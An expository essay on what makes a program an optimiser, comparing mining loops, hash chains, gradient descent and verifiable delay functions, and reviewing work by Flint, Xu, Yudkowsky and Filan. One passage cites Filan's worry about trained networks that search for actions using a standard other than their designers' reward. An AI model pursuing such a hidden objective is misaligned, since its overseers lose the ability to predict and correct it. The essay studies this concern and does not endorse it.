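The two programs also differ in how much work it takes to check their results. Checking a nonce from the mining loop takes one hash, while checking the result of the hash chain means repeating all million hashes. This suggests that the mining loop has an objective that can be stated independently of the loop, while the hash chain's only objective is to carry out its own procedure.

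The suggestion fits these two programs, but cryptographers have built functions that it does not fit. Such functions could protect a public lottery that derives its winning number from the closing prices of many stocks. A trader who could influence 20 of those prices at the last moment, by choosing between two trades in each stock, could simulate about a million outcomes and pick the best. If the lottery passes the prices through a function that takes an hour to compute, the market closes before the trader knows which trades to make. A long hash chain would provide the delay, but anyone checking the draw would have to repeat the whole computation.

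*Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019; first released in 2018) defines a type of function that avoids this. Computing it takes a chosen number *t* of steps, and even a very large number of processors can't make the computation much faster. Each input has one correct output, nobody can feasibly get a wrong one accepted, and the time needed to check an output grows far more slowly than *t*.

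A simple forerunner is computing a square root in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by a prime *p* counts. If *p* leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and *x* has a square root, then *x*^((*p* + 1)/4) is one. With *p* = 23 and *x* = 13, the exponent is 6. 13² leaves 8 and 13⁴ leaves 18, so 13⁶ leaves the same remainder as 18 × 8, which is 6. Squaring 6 confirms the answer, since 36 leaves 13. The other root, 17, also passes this check, so a lottery would need a rule for choosing between them. For large primes, finding a root takes many multiplications, while checking it takes one.

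The program that finds this root does not try candidates. It raises a number to a power that depends only on *p*, just as the hash chain applies its hash a set number of times. The condition "the square of the answer is *x*" describes the result correctly, but the program never tests it.

Boneh and colleagues do not count the square root as a full verifiable delay function, because its running time is limited by the length of the prime. Pietrzak's function can be made to run for as long as one likes. It starts with a number *x* and squares it *T* times, always keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N* whose prime factors nobody involved knows. The result is *y* = *x*^(2^*T*). To convince a checker, the prover also sends the value halfway through, *m* = *x*^(2^(*T*/2)). The original claim then splits into two claims about half as many squarings:

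*m* = *x*^(2^(*T*/2)) and *y* = *m*^(2^(*T*/2)).

Checking both claims separately would save no work, so the checker picks a random number *r* and combines them. With *x*′ = *x*^*r* · *m* and *y*′ = *m*^*r* · *y*, the two claims together imply that *y*′ = *x*′^(2^(*T*/2)), and if the original claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Each round halves the number of squarings until only one remains, so 2^40 squarings, about a trillion, take 40 rounds. The proof is about 10 kilobytes, and checking it takes about as much computation as three ordinary RSA encryptions with a full-length exponent. The prover can replace the checker's random choices with a hash of the values sent so far, and can then publish the proof for anyone to check.

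Even the hash chain can be made quick to check. Boneh and colleagues describe proof systems that attach a short certificate to the result of almost any computation, including a chain of hashes. When they wrote, producing a certificate took over 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and they put much of their effort into reducing this. A simpler method is to publish every thousandth link of the chain. A thousand computers can then check one stretch each and finish in a thousandth of the time, though together they still compute a million hashes. Neither method makes the chain select anything, so quick checking is not enough to give a program an objective.

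Easy checking isn't necessary for selection either. A program that returns the best of a million nonces clearly selects among them, but hashing the returned nonce shows only how low its hash is. Without a certificate, a checker has to repeat the other 999,999 trials to confirm that no other nonce gives a lower hash.

Boneh and colleagues credit Cohen with a currency design that uses both types of program in turn. A miner who has proved ownership of *N* units of some resource, such as disk space, hashes a shared challenge with each of *N* numbers and keeps the number that gives the lowest hash. The miner then runs a delay function for a time proportional to that hash, and the first to finish adds the block. Doubling a miner's resources roughly halves the average wait. Other participants can check the delay with little computation, and they can compute a single hash to confirm that the chosen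 number gives the stated value. They don't need to confirm that the value was the lowest, since a miner who chose a worse number would only wait longer. The results of both stages are easy to check, but only the first stage chooses among candidates.

### The mining loop as a counter

One hash also leaves something unchecked in the original mining loop. It shows that the returned nonce passes, but not that it is the first to pass, which is what the loop actually returns. Someone interested in this second fact could write the following program:

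```
count_failures(header, target):
    count = 0
    while hash(header, count) >= target:
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

This program counts how many nonces fail before the first success. It is also the mining loop with its variable renamed, and a compiler would turn both into the same machine code. Because the loop starts at 0 and goes up by 1, the first nonce that passes always equals the number of failures before it.

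Counting doesn't sound like pursuing a goal. The C programming language has a standard function that measures the length of a text by counting characters until it reaches a zero byte, and few people would say it is looking for a zero byte. Someone might run the mining loop on many headers to count the attempts each one takes and study how these waiting times vary, and have no use for a low hash. If one person can use the same code to search and another can use it to measure, it is hard to see how the code could contain the goal.

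The objection is right that the code doesn't treat a hash below the target as a success or one above it as a failure, except by stopping in the first case and continuing in the second. But describing the program as counting doesn't remove the comparison. That description still has to mention hashes that are not below the target, and the result of each comparison decides whether the count goes up. The hash chain can't be similarly described in terms of candidates that pass or fail.

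The two descriptions also differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a fault makes the program skip nonces 100 to 199. For about one header in 10,500, the first nonce that passes is among those skipped, and the program continues until it finds a later one. The later nonce is just as good for a miner, but someone who wanted the count gets a wrong answer. Whether the program has made a mistake therefore depends on what it is for, which is determined by its users and designers and not by its code.

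The objection therefore counts against the claim that the code alone shows what somebody wants, but not against the weaker claim that the mining loop sorts candidates by a property of their hashes, which is true under both descriptions.

### What source code can reveal

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits a tool meant to read any program and report whether it has an objective. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's input-output function. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

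The proof for one example is short. Suppose that a tool could always tell whether a program returns a passing nonce for every header, and assume that the mining loop does so. Take any program Q that needs no input, and build a new program:

```
R(header, target):
    run Q
    return A(header, target)
```

R gives the same answers as the mining loop if Q stops, and never returns anything if Q runs forever. The tool's output for R would therefore show whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the tool can't exist.

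The theorem is about a method that works for all programs. People can still prove what a particular program does, and they regularly do so for sorting programs. The theorem also assumes unlimited running time. If a program has to answer within an hour, a tool could in principle run it on all 2^608 headers, though this is no more practical than the lookup table. The theorem doesn't apply to properties that every program has, such as maximising some utility function in the trivial sense, because a tool that checks for one can always answer "yes".

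Rice's theorem does not cover mechanistic properties, because two programs with the same input-output function can differ in them. A tool can easily tell, for instance, whether a program's text contains a comparison. But some mechanistic questions are undecidable for other reasons. In R, the comparison with the target runs only if Q stops, and no tool can determine that for every Q, so no tool can always tell whether a comparison written in a program will run. Defining objectives by mechanism therefore avoids Rice's theorem but does not guarantee that a tool can check whether a program meets the definition.

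Mark Xu (2021), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, uses an analogy from the theory of computation to explain how the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of moves leads to acceptance.

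Any nondeterministic automaton can be converted into a deterministic one that accepts the same strings, but the new machine may be much larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs only 21 states to accept exactly the strings of zeros and ones whose twentieth symbol from the end is a one. Whenever it reads a one, it can treat that symbol as the twentieth from the end, and it accepts if exactly 19 more symbols follow. A deterministic automaton has to keep track of the last 20 symbols, which takes 2^20 states, or 1,048,576.

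The strings a machine accepts therefore don't determine whether it is nondeterministic. Xu proposes two meanings for the term. A machine is *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal transitions are, and *behaviourally* nondeterministic to the extent that describing its behaviour as nondeterministic makes the description shorter. A deterministic machine that imitates a nondeterministic one is mechanistically deterministic but behaviourally nondeterministic. A commenter on the post objected that no physical machine has nondeterministic transitions, since real mechanisms are either deterministic or random. The objection makes the analogy less concrete, but the two meanings don't depend on the analogy.

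The table with 2^608 entries fits the same pattern. Its behaviour is simplest to describe as a miner's, since "it returns the first nonce that passes" is far shorter than a list of its entries, but its mechanism is a table lookup with no search and no target. The program that returns 813,204 is simplest to describe as a constant in both behaviour and mechanism.

Xu also conjectures that the two senses usually go together for goals. Under suitable assumptions, such as complicated goals and varied environments, a system that tends to achieve its goal would contain explicit optimisation, and one that appears to have a simple goal would represent that goal explicitly. Mining strongly supports something like the first conjecture. In the random oracle model, a small program can only succeed on new headers by evaluating candidates, and rules of thumb could not replace this because there are no patterns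 for them to use. Mining supports the second conjecture much less, since the bound is equally compatible with a chip that spreads the test over its circuit.

Xu's own example of a loose connection is a maze-solver, which might search systematically or rely on good rules of thumb. The same commenter replied that the two solvers would behave differently in some mazes, and that people can confuse them only because they test them on a limited number. The four-megabyte table of past nonces is a clear example, since it matches the winning nonce of every block so far but fails on the next one. In a maze, however, a rule such as "keep a hand on the right-hand wall" can succeed in many mazes its designer never saw, without comparing any routes. Success on new mazes is therefore much weaker evidence of a search than success on new headers.

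## A program that computes the square root of two

Many numerical programs start with a guess and correct it repeatedly. Like the right-hand rule in a maze, they succeed without comparing candidates. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses one such program to introduce a definition of optimisation based on whether a system still ends up in the same place after somebody interferes with it. The definition mentions neither comparison nor search.

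The program computes √2. With shorter variable names, the code is:

```
estimate = 1.0
step_size = 0.001
while True:
    objective = (estimate**2 - 2)**2
    gradient = 4 * estimate * (estimate**2 - 2)
    if abs(gradient) < 0.00000001:
        break
    estimate = estimate - gradient * step_size
```

If *x* is the estimate, the objective is (*x*² − 2)². It equals 0 when *x*² = 2 and is positive otherwise, so a lower score means a better estimate. The gradient is the slope of this function, 4*x*(*x*² − 2). At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the score falls as *x* increases. The program therefore raises *x* by 4 × 0.001, to 1.004. The slope there is about −3.984, so the next estimate is about 1.007984. The steps shrink as the slope flattens near √2, and the program stops after about 1,300 steps.

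### An objective that the program never uses

The program computes `objective` on every pass but never uses the value. Deleting the line that computes it changes none of the estimates, and if someone changes the 2 in that line to a 3, the program still returns √2. If they make the same change in the gradient line instead, the program returns √3, even though the objective line still measures how close each estimate's square is to 2.

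Only the gradient determines the program's steps, and a person derived the gradient's formula from the objective before the program ran. Someone also derived the formula in the one-line program for 1/√*x* from an objective beforehand, but the programmer left that objective out of the code.

This is awkward for Hubinger and colleagues, who require an explicitly represented objective. Flint's program contains one, but it computes the same estimates in the same order without that line. If the unused line satisfied the requirement, a programmer could turn a program into an optimiser by adding a line that does nothing. A sensible reading is that the representation has to affect what the system does. On that reading, Flint's program doesn't meet the requirement with or without the line, unless the gradient formula counts as a representation of the objective it was derived from.

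### Changing the estimate while the program runs

Suppose someone pauses the program when its estimate is 1.2, changes the estimate to 5 and lets the program continue. The slope at 5 is 4 × 5 × 23 = 460, so the next estimate is 5 − 0.46 = 4.54, and the one after that is about 4.20. The estimate continues down to √2. Flint points out that most code does not behave like this. Overwriting a variable mid-run usually has no effect, crashes the program or produces a wrong answer.

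He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a state in a smaller target set, and that still does so when perturbed. The definition covers physical systems too. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint tends to produce a house, and if someone removes a wall, the builders put it back. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where the others come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

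Flint says that his concept is very close to that of an attractor, the mathematical term for a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. A later review of the essay argued that the condition about perturbations is redundant, because a perturbed system behaves like one that started in the new state. If that state is in the basin, the system will reach the target anyway.

Flint also claims that the perturbed program, given time to converge fully, returns the same number as an undisturbed one, down to the last bit. The code stops before it converges fully, so it returns about 1.41421356175 when it approaches √2 from below and about 1.41421356299 when it approaches from above. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint conceded that most numerical algorithms are less stable than he had claimed.

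### A hash chain with one line changed

The stopping test is the only comparison in the program, and a fixed number of steps can replace it:

```
root(start):
    value = start
    repeat 2,000 times:
        value = value - 0.004 * value * (value**2 - 2)
    return value
```

Starting from 1, this version returns √2 correct to thirteen decimal places. If someone overwrites the value with 5 after 200 steps, the remaining 1,800 steps are more than enough to correct it, so the program still passes Flint's test. But if someone resets the value to 1 with ten steps left, the program returns about 1.04. The original version would have kept going until the slope was nearly 0.

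This program differs from the hash chain only in its loop count and the line inside the loop, but that line affects errors differently. Near √2, each step shrinks an error by about 1.6%, so runs that start from different values converge. In the hash chain, each step sends neighbouring values to unrelated numbers, and later steps don't bring them back together.

There is therefore more than one way to design a program to reach a particular result. The mining loop uses a comparison, which the hash chain lacks, to reject nonces that fail. The root program never rejects an estimate, but uses its error to compute a better one.

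### Which starting values work

Flint writes that the initial estimate "can be any number whatsoever". The code doesn't bear this out. The figures below come from working through its arithmetic, not from the essay. Each pass replaces *x* with

*x* × (1.008 − 0.004*x*²).

If *x* starts at 0, the slope is 0 and the program stops at once with the wrong answer. A small negative start leads to −√2, whose square is also 2. For starts larger than about 15.9, the bracket is negative, so the first step overshoots 0. At *x* = √502, or about 22.4, the bracket is exactly −1 and the estimate jumps back and forth between 22.4 and −22.4, while from any larger start each jump is bigger than the last.

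| Starting value | Where the original program ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −√2 |
| 15 | √2 |
| 16 | −√2 |
| 22 | √2 |
| 23 | no answer: the estimates grow until the program crashes |

Starting from 23, the program crashes on the eighth pass. The idle objective line matters only here, because it computes the fourth power of an already enormous number. Without it, the program would crash one pass later.

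A smaller step size *s* widens the range, since the limit is √(2 + 1/(2*s*)), but no fixed step size removes the limit. With *s* = 0.0001, the limit is about 70.7 and the program takes roughly ten times as many steps.

Only about 1.7% of the finite numbers that a standard 64-bit variable can hold lead to either root, although Flint describes the basin as containing every number that the variable can hold. Such a variable can hold about 1.8 × 10^19 finite numbers, spread fairly evenly over more than 600 orders of magnitude. About half are too large to lead to a root, and nearly all the rest are so close to 0 that the slope is already small enough to stop the program.

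The definition holds despite these mistakes, because it allows a basin to have limits and a target set to have more than one member. The program still reaches √2 from every starting number between 0.001 and 15. The mistakes do show that the size of a basin depends on how it is measured. The starting numbers that work fill most of the number line from −22.4 to 22.4, but they are a small minority of the numbers the computer can store.

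### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimising systems. One is *robustness*, which is how many aspects of a system someone can perturb, and by how much, without stopping it from reaching the target. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the whole system more robust. Flint concludes that optimisation is a matter of degree.

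*Duality* is the extent to which the part of a system that optimises can be separated from the part it optimises. In the root program, the code and step size optimise the estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate, the program usually still converges on √2. But if they set the step size to 0, the estimate never changes again, and if they set it to −0.001, each step moves the estimate further from √2. A robot moving a vase has the same division, since it can cope with a displaced vase but not with a cut wire. A tree lacks this division because, although it grows back after losing a branch, no separate part of it produces the growth.

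One reader doubted that a fragile engine is a reliable sign of duality, because engineers could build an AI system that survives the loss of a server or even small bugs in its own code. Such a system would still be an engine separate from the world it optimises. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

*Retargetability* is the property that lets a miner redirect the mining loop by changing its target, and Flint adds that the change must be microscopic. Replacing a 2 with a 3 is enough to redirect the square root program. Someone can redirect the vase robot by changing a few memory cells, but redirecting the ball would require reshaping the valley. Flint places the tree in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

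A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Adding the robot to the valley makes the system better at handling obstacles, but also creates many new ways to break it with a tiny change, such as flipping a single bit of the robot's code.

### Perturbing the hash programs

The same test gives different results for the mining loop (A), the hash chain (B) and the program that returns the best of a million nonces (C).

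If someone overwrites A's nonce, the loop continues from the new number and still finds a nonce that passes. If they move it backwards, A repeats some failed trials and returns the same nonce as before. If they move it forwards past the first nonce that passes, A returns a later one. Either result would satisfy a miner, but not someone counting failures, so A is robust only if the target set contains every passing nonce, not just the first. A is also fragile in other places. For example, overwriting the header makes it search for a nonce that is useless for the real block.

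Program A does not fit the wording of the definition perfectly. A reader asked Flint what it means to "evolve towards" a target, since this could mean getting closer to it, which requires some measure of distance, or only reaching it. Program A reaches its target without ever getting closer, so it counts as an optimising system only if reaching the target is enough.

B fails the way the billiard table does. If someone changes its running value halfway through, the remaining 500,000 hashes produce an output unrelated to the original output. The version of C that adds up its hashes is more like the satellite, because an error in its running total neither grows nor shrinks. Adding 5 to the total makes the final sum 5 too high.

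C is less robust than A, even though it solves a harder problem. If someone sets its record of the best hash to 0 after 1,000 trials, no later hash can be lower, so the other 999,000 trials have no effect and C returns the best nonce of the first thousand. That nonce's hash will typically start with about 10 zero bits instead of 20. If they instead set the record to the highest possible value, C replaces its best nonce so far with the next one it tries. If this happens halfway through a run, C loses the run's best nonce half of the time.

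Program C is a better example of an optimiser than program A if the criterion is progress towards the objective. A is the better example if the criterion is robustness to perturbation, because it stores nothing from its failed trials that could be corrupted, while C depends on a record that it never checks.

A programmer could change C to store only the best nonce and recompute that nonce's hash before each comparison, so that there would be no separate record to overwrite. The new version would need about twice as much hashing and would return the same nonce as the original for every header. Two programs with the same input-output function can therefore differ in robustness. The test concerns how a program's internal state behaves during a run, which a list of inputs and outputs leaves out.

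### A solver that finds the answer in one step

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, objected in the comments on Flint's essay that the definition requires time. A system has to start outside the target set and end inside it, but some programs find a minimum without improving a guess. Wentworth's example differentiates a function symbolically and then solves for the point where the slope is 0. For a quadratic function *ax*² + *bx* + *c* with *a* > 0, the slope is 2*ax* + *b*, so the whole program could be:

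```
return -b / (2*a)
```

For 2*x*² − 12*x* + 7, it returns 3, the value of *x* that minimises the expression. It solves this optimisation problem exactly, but it has no intermediate estimate that someone could alter.

Flint asked why the need for time was a problem. Wentworth answered that an optimisation problem contains no reference to time, so it would be surprising if solving one had to involve time. He also considered solvers that call an iterative routine for part of the work. Suppose a solver has to minimise *x*³ − 6*x* for positive *x*. The slope is 3*x*² − 6, which is 0 when *x*² = 2, so the solver could finish by calling Flint's program. That routine would recover from perturbations, but its objective would be (*x*² − 2)² rather than *x*³ − 6*x*. Wentworth argued that the iterations optimise a subproblem, while the step that solves the original problem is still a single piece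 of algebra.

In a later discussion, another commenter suggested that every solver has a path after all, because a computer running the algebraic solver passes through a series of physical states, the first of which can serve as the starting point. Flint himself insists on describing programs this way, as physical machines whose states include all their memory. Wentworth replied that the states before the calculation may not overlap with the states after it. The target set would then lie outside the starting set, whereas the definition requires it to be a smaller part of that set.

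The solver would fail the test even if we avoided this problem by enlarging the basin to include every state, finished or not, of a working machine that runs it. If someone changes *b* from −12 to −8 just before the division, the program returns 2, and no later step brings it back to the path described in the commenter's reply.

The best answer to Wentworth is probably that Flint's definition describes steering systems and does not cover all solvers. The linear-program solver in Skalse's post could work by improving a guess or entirely by algebra. It would be a solver either way, but only some designs would recover if their working memory were changed.

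Recovery is also easy to add by putting `x = -b / (2*a)` inside an endless loop, so that the program corrects any change to *x* on the next pass. The program is now an optimising system for the value 3, although it finds that value by the same method as before.

### How small the target set has to be

The commenter who proposed the path also asked what "smaller" means. If a system can end up in any state but one, its target set is smaller than its basin, but few people would call it an optimiser. In the comments, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by the size of the target set relative to the basin. A rock lying in a box has a degree of 0, because it can stay wherever someone puts it, so the two sets are the same.

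This measure gives high scores to some very simple programs. Another reader imagined one that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 64 bits, the program takes 2^64 possible values to a single one, and the ratio grows without limit as the variable gets larger. The mining loop only takes its nonce to a set that contains about one number in 2^20, so by this measure it optimises far less than the program that sets a variable to 0. The reader suggested also counting how many other optimising systems share the same target set, since a target that many systems reach is probably an easy one.

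Even the hash chain has a small target set of a kind. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, some 256-bit numbers are not the hash of any other, and each further hash reduces the number of possible results. If a fraction *f* of all values is possible before a hash, about 1 − e^(−*f*) is possible after it. This leaves 63% of values after one hash, 47% after two and roughly 2/*n* after *n*, so after 500,000 hashes only about one value in 250,000 is still possible. Whatever someone does to the chain's running value during the first half of its million steps, the output will be in this set, so on a literal reading of the definition the hash chain is an optimising system.

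Nobody would choose that set as a target, and in practice the only way to tell whether a given number belongs to it is to know a starting value that leads there. One reader of the essay argued that applying the definition depends mostly on this type of judgement. A system seems to optimise when the observer regards its end states as a natural class, and observers with different experience may recognise different classes.

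The choice of target can also change whether a physical system counts as an optimising system. Another reader pointed out that on a frictionless billiard table, all the balls would eventually fall into the pockets, except any caught in a repeating pattern. The table is an optimising system for balls in pockets if we treat friction as an outside disturbance, but not if we treat it as part of the system.

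The essay *Defining optimization* separates two problems with definitions of optimisation. The first is that you can always name whatever happened as the target. This works like the trivial utility function, and a definition needs some condition to exclude it. Taking the set of possible hash-chain outputs as the target comes close to this. The second is that very simple systems with attractors really do converge, so most proposed definitions would count them as optimising, although people are usually interested in optimisation because its results are surprising or impressive. The program that sets a variable to 0 is an example of the second problem. It meets Flint's definition with a natural enough target, but reaching that target is not difficult.

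## A bottle cap and a liver

A definition can require a surprising result by measuring how surprising the result is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, proposed such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way to count them or to weight them by how likely they are when nothing is optimising. The score is then

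optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

With eight equally likely outcomes, reaching the best one scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Yudkowsky points out that real achievements can score very highly. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, so such a play scores far more than 40 bits.

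### Scoring the hash programs

Suppose that the possible outcomes are the 2^256 hashes, and that every hash below 2^236 is equally good and every other hash equally bad. The mining loop (A) scores 20 bits on every run, because one hash in 2^20 is below the target. The hash chain (B) scores 20 bits about once in a million runs and otherwise 0. The ordering could also be graded, so that a lower hash is always better, and this changes the scores:

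| Program | Average bits if the hash only has to pass | Average bits if lower is always better |
|---|---|---|
| A, the mining loop | 20 | 21.4 |
| B, the hash chain | 0.00002 | 1.4 |
| C, the best of a million | 12.3 | 20.8 |

A random hash scores 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, on average on the graded ordering, which is why B scores more than 0. A gains the same amount, since its hash is equally likely to be anywhere below the target. C trails A by almost 8 bits on the first ordering, where it often scores 0, but by less than 1 bit on the second.

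B scores far higher on a third ordering, which ranks the number it returned above all others. Only one of the 2^256 possible outcomes ranks that high, so B scores 256 bits. This ordering is the trivial utility function again, and one built the same way would give 256 bits to any program that returns a 256-bit number. A score is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason for the ordering other than the result itself.

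Yudkowsky discusses the same problem using 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking sequence, and asks how anyone could tell that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. Naming B's output as its goal takes 256 bits and saves 256 bits, and the next input needs a new goal. The statement that A's hashes start with 20 zeros saves 20 bits on every run, so it soon saves more bits than it takes to state.

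He adds the condition that no description that avoids optimisation works better. A coin that always lands heads, for instance, can be described without saying that it wants to. Talk of optimisation is useful when people can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it. In the mining loop, for example, anyone can predict that the hash will be below the target, but nobody can predict the nonce.

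The formula does not depend on how a program reached its result. The program that returns the stored nonce 813,204 scores 20 bits on its one header, just as the mining loop does. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials, so a miner who succeeds at once scores the same as one who needs five million attempts.

Another reader questioned whether a higher score is always better evidence of an optimiser. Suppose a machine either runs A or returns a random hash, and its output starts with exactly 10 zero bits. Only about one random hash in a thousand does at least this well. But A would never have returned that hash, so the machine must have returned a random one, despite its score of 10 bits.

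### Filan's objections to judging by results

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, criticised definitions based on results in his essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). He worried that people might write programs that contain optimisers without realising it. His example was a trained neural network that searches for actions using a standard other than its designers' reward. Hubinger and colleagues later illustrated the same danger with their maze agent.

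Filan therefore wanted a definition that someone could check from a program's source code without running the program. He rejected defining an optimiser as a system whose behaviour people can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it pursues a goal. Someone with the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so the system would no longer count as an optimiser.

He argued mainly against the view that a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. He counted Yudkowsky's definition as a version of this view. His first counterexample, which he credited to Abram Demski, was the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, or with a loose one, much more of the water would evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object whose designer wanted the water to stay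 in.

With a suitable baseline, Yudkowsky's formula gives the cap an enormous score. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10^25 molecules. If each were equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle, finding them all inside would score 1.7 × 10^25 bits, compared with 20 for the mining loop. But if the goal is only that 99% of the water remains after a minute, an open bottle on a table meets it too, so the cap scores about 0.

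Filan conceded that the cap was not a compelling counterexample, because Yudkowsky could reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". But Filan was uneasy with this reply, because he thought a system should still count as an optimiser even if it falls short of the best result in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code.

His second counterexample is his own liver, which is complex and hard to describe. Without it he would die, and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. But it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance, and better to say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

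Filan concluded that a definition of optimisation should involve the internal details of the algorithm a system runs. He regards gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a guess up the slope of an objective, as optimisation because he can tell that each step improves the guess a little. Checking for such improvement takes some care, because the square root program makes its estimate worse at every step when it starts from 23, although its code is the same as when it starts from 1.

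In a later review of his essay, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He thought his main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoids the counterexamples in the essay, ideally one that people could apply without running the system. To his knowledge, nobody had developed one, and he did not think the essay had started a fruitful public discussion.

### Products of optimisation

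One reader was surprised that nobody had made the simpler reply to Filan that the cap and the liver are products of optimisers. Somebody designed the cap to keep water in, and natural selection shaped the liver. The reader suggested that if a system makes some objective much higher than it would otherwise be, it is "downstream" of an optimiser for that objective, but need not be one itself. Yudkowsky similarly allows people to call a Toyota Corolla an optimised object because it helps them achieve their goals.

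The distinction between an optimiser and its product is sound, but the proposed test for products fails. Filan answered that there would be no Holiday Inn hotels without the Earth's crust, so the test implies that the crust comes from something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns. The test also still implies that his liver comes from something that optimises his income. A pebble that happens to fit the neck of a bottle is another counterexample, since it keeps water in but nobody made it to do so.

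The reader then added that the optimiser must be among the causes of the system. This excludes the hotels, which came long after the crust, but it does not explain why the liver is for digestion rather than income. Another commenter suggested looking at the steps between a system and its distant effects. The liver affects the bank balance by keeping its owner healthy, so "health optimiser" is a better description of it.

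But the liver also affects health only by changing the chemicals in the blood. The same reasoning could lead to the conclusion that every system optimises only its own exact physical effects. The commenter proposed preventing this by penalising complicated descriptions, with a penalty that might depend on what the observer already knows. Most people would then say that the liver optimises health, while a medical scientist would find "removes toxins" almost as simple and more accurate. This is a reasonable account of how people choose descriptions, but it makes the liver's objective depend on the observer, and Filan wanted a definition that didn't depend on the observer.

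A product of optimisation can also be an optimiser. Natural selection produced humans, who can plan and compare alternatives. Somebody wrote the mining loop for a purpose, and the loop still tests new candidates whenever it gets a new header. The program that only returns 813,204 is a product of the same search, but it doesn't test any candidates. So the cap's history explains why it fits the bottle, but can't show that the cap isn't an optimiser.

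### Success in a wider range of situations

A different reply compares an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has robotic arms and the means to manufacture things. Anyone can unscrew the ordinary cap, but people would probably never get the intelligent one off. The commenter concluded that a real optimiser succeeds in a much larger set of environments, including ones where others try to stop it. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* similarly compares AlphaGo, which always tries to win at the board game Go, with a language model before further training, which may do something radically different if its prompt changes.

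Another reader asked how to count or weight the environments, since a boulder does better than a person in many contexts and at many tasks. A bottle cap keeps working during a power cut that stops a mining computer. The imaginary table with an entry for each of 2^608 headers is also a problem for this reply, because the table succeeds on as many headers as the mining loop but never searches.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes the idea more exact, using a simulated grid whose cells are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A pattern *p* is robust for a property *P* within a set of contexts *C* if every run that starts with *p* in one of those contexts eventually has the property. A pattern seems more like an optimiser if *C* is larger or *P* is more restrictive.

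The essay's equivalent of a bottle cap is a block, four live cells in a square. Each cell has three live neighbours, so the block stays as it is. The equivalent of Flint's ball in a valley is an eater, a pattern that can absorb a glider (a small moving pattern) and return to its original shape. If the board contains only an eater and gliders heading towards it, only the eater eventually remains. On this account the eater is an optimising system and the block is not.

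The block can still repair some damage. If one of its cells dies, the empty place has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. But live cells added next to the block can destroy it. The block therefore looks like a small optimising system if *C* includes only the loss of one cell, and like a fragile object if *C* also includes added cells.

The essay originally listed the empty board as an optimising system too, because if small groups of cells that can't survive are added, they die out and leave the board empty again. It no longer does, because any finite pattern recovers in the same way when such cells appear in the empty area around it. The essay does not settle how to measure the size of *C* or *P*, so counting the environments in which a system succeeds can help to compare two bottle caps only after someone has chosen which environments matter.

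### Boiling bubbles and ignorance

Another of Filan's readers argued that optimisers exist only in the minds of the people who describe them, and compared bacteria with bubbles in a pot of boiling water. Bacteria move towards sugar, grow, divide and eventually die, while bubbles move towards lower pressure, grow, split and disappear at the surface. The two look similar from the outside, but people don't usually think of bubbles as trying to survive.

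The commenter's explanation is that people understand how bubbles work and can make more whenever they like. If they understood a bacterium or a worm equally well, it might no longer seem like an agent either. On this view, people call something an optimiser because they don't know how it works, and the word no longer applies once they do.

Filan replied with the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm, which chooses repeatedly between options such as slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. In a common version, each machine's score is its average payout so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of pulls and *n* is the number of pulls of that machine. The algorithm chooses the machine with the highest score. If one machine has paid 0.5 on average over 100 pulls and another has paid 0.4 over 10, their scores are 0.81 and 1.37, so the algorithm chooses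 the second machine, which gives it more data on that machine's payouts.

Filan said that he could understand this algorithm down to the physical level and reproduce it at will, but it still seemed like optimisation to him. The commenter was unsure about the algorithm but suspected that it described an agent following a procedure, not a physical system without one. This doesn't seem to be a good answer, because a computer can run UCB without anyone following it.

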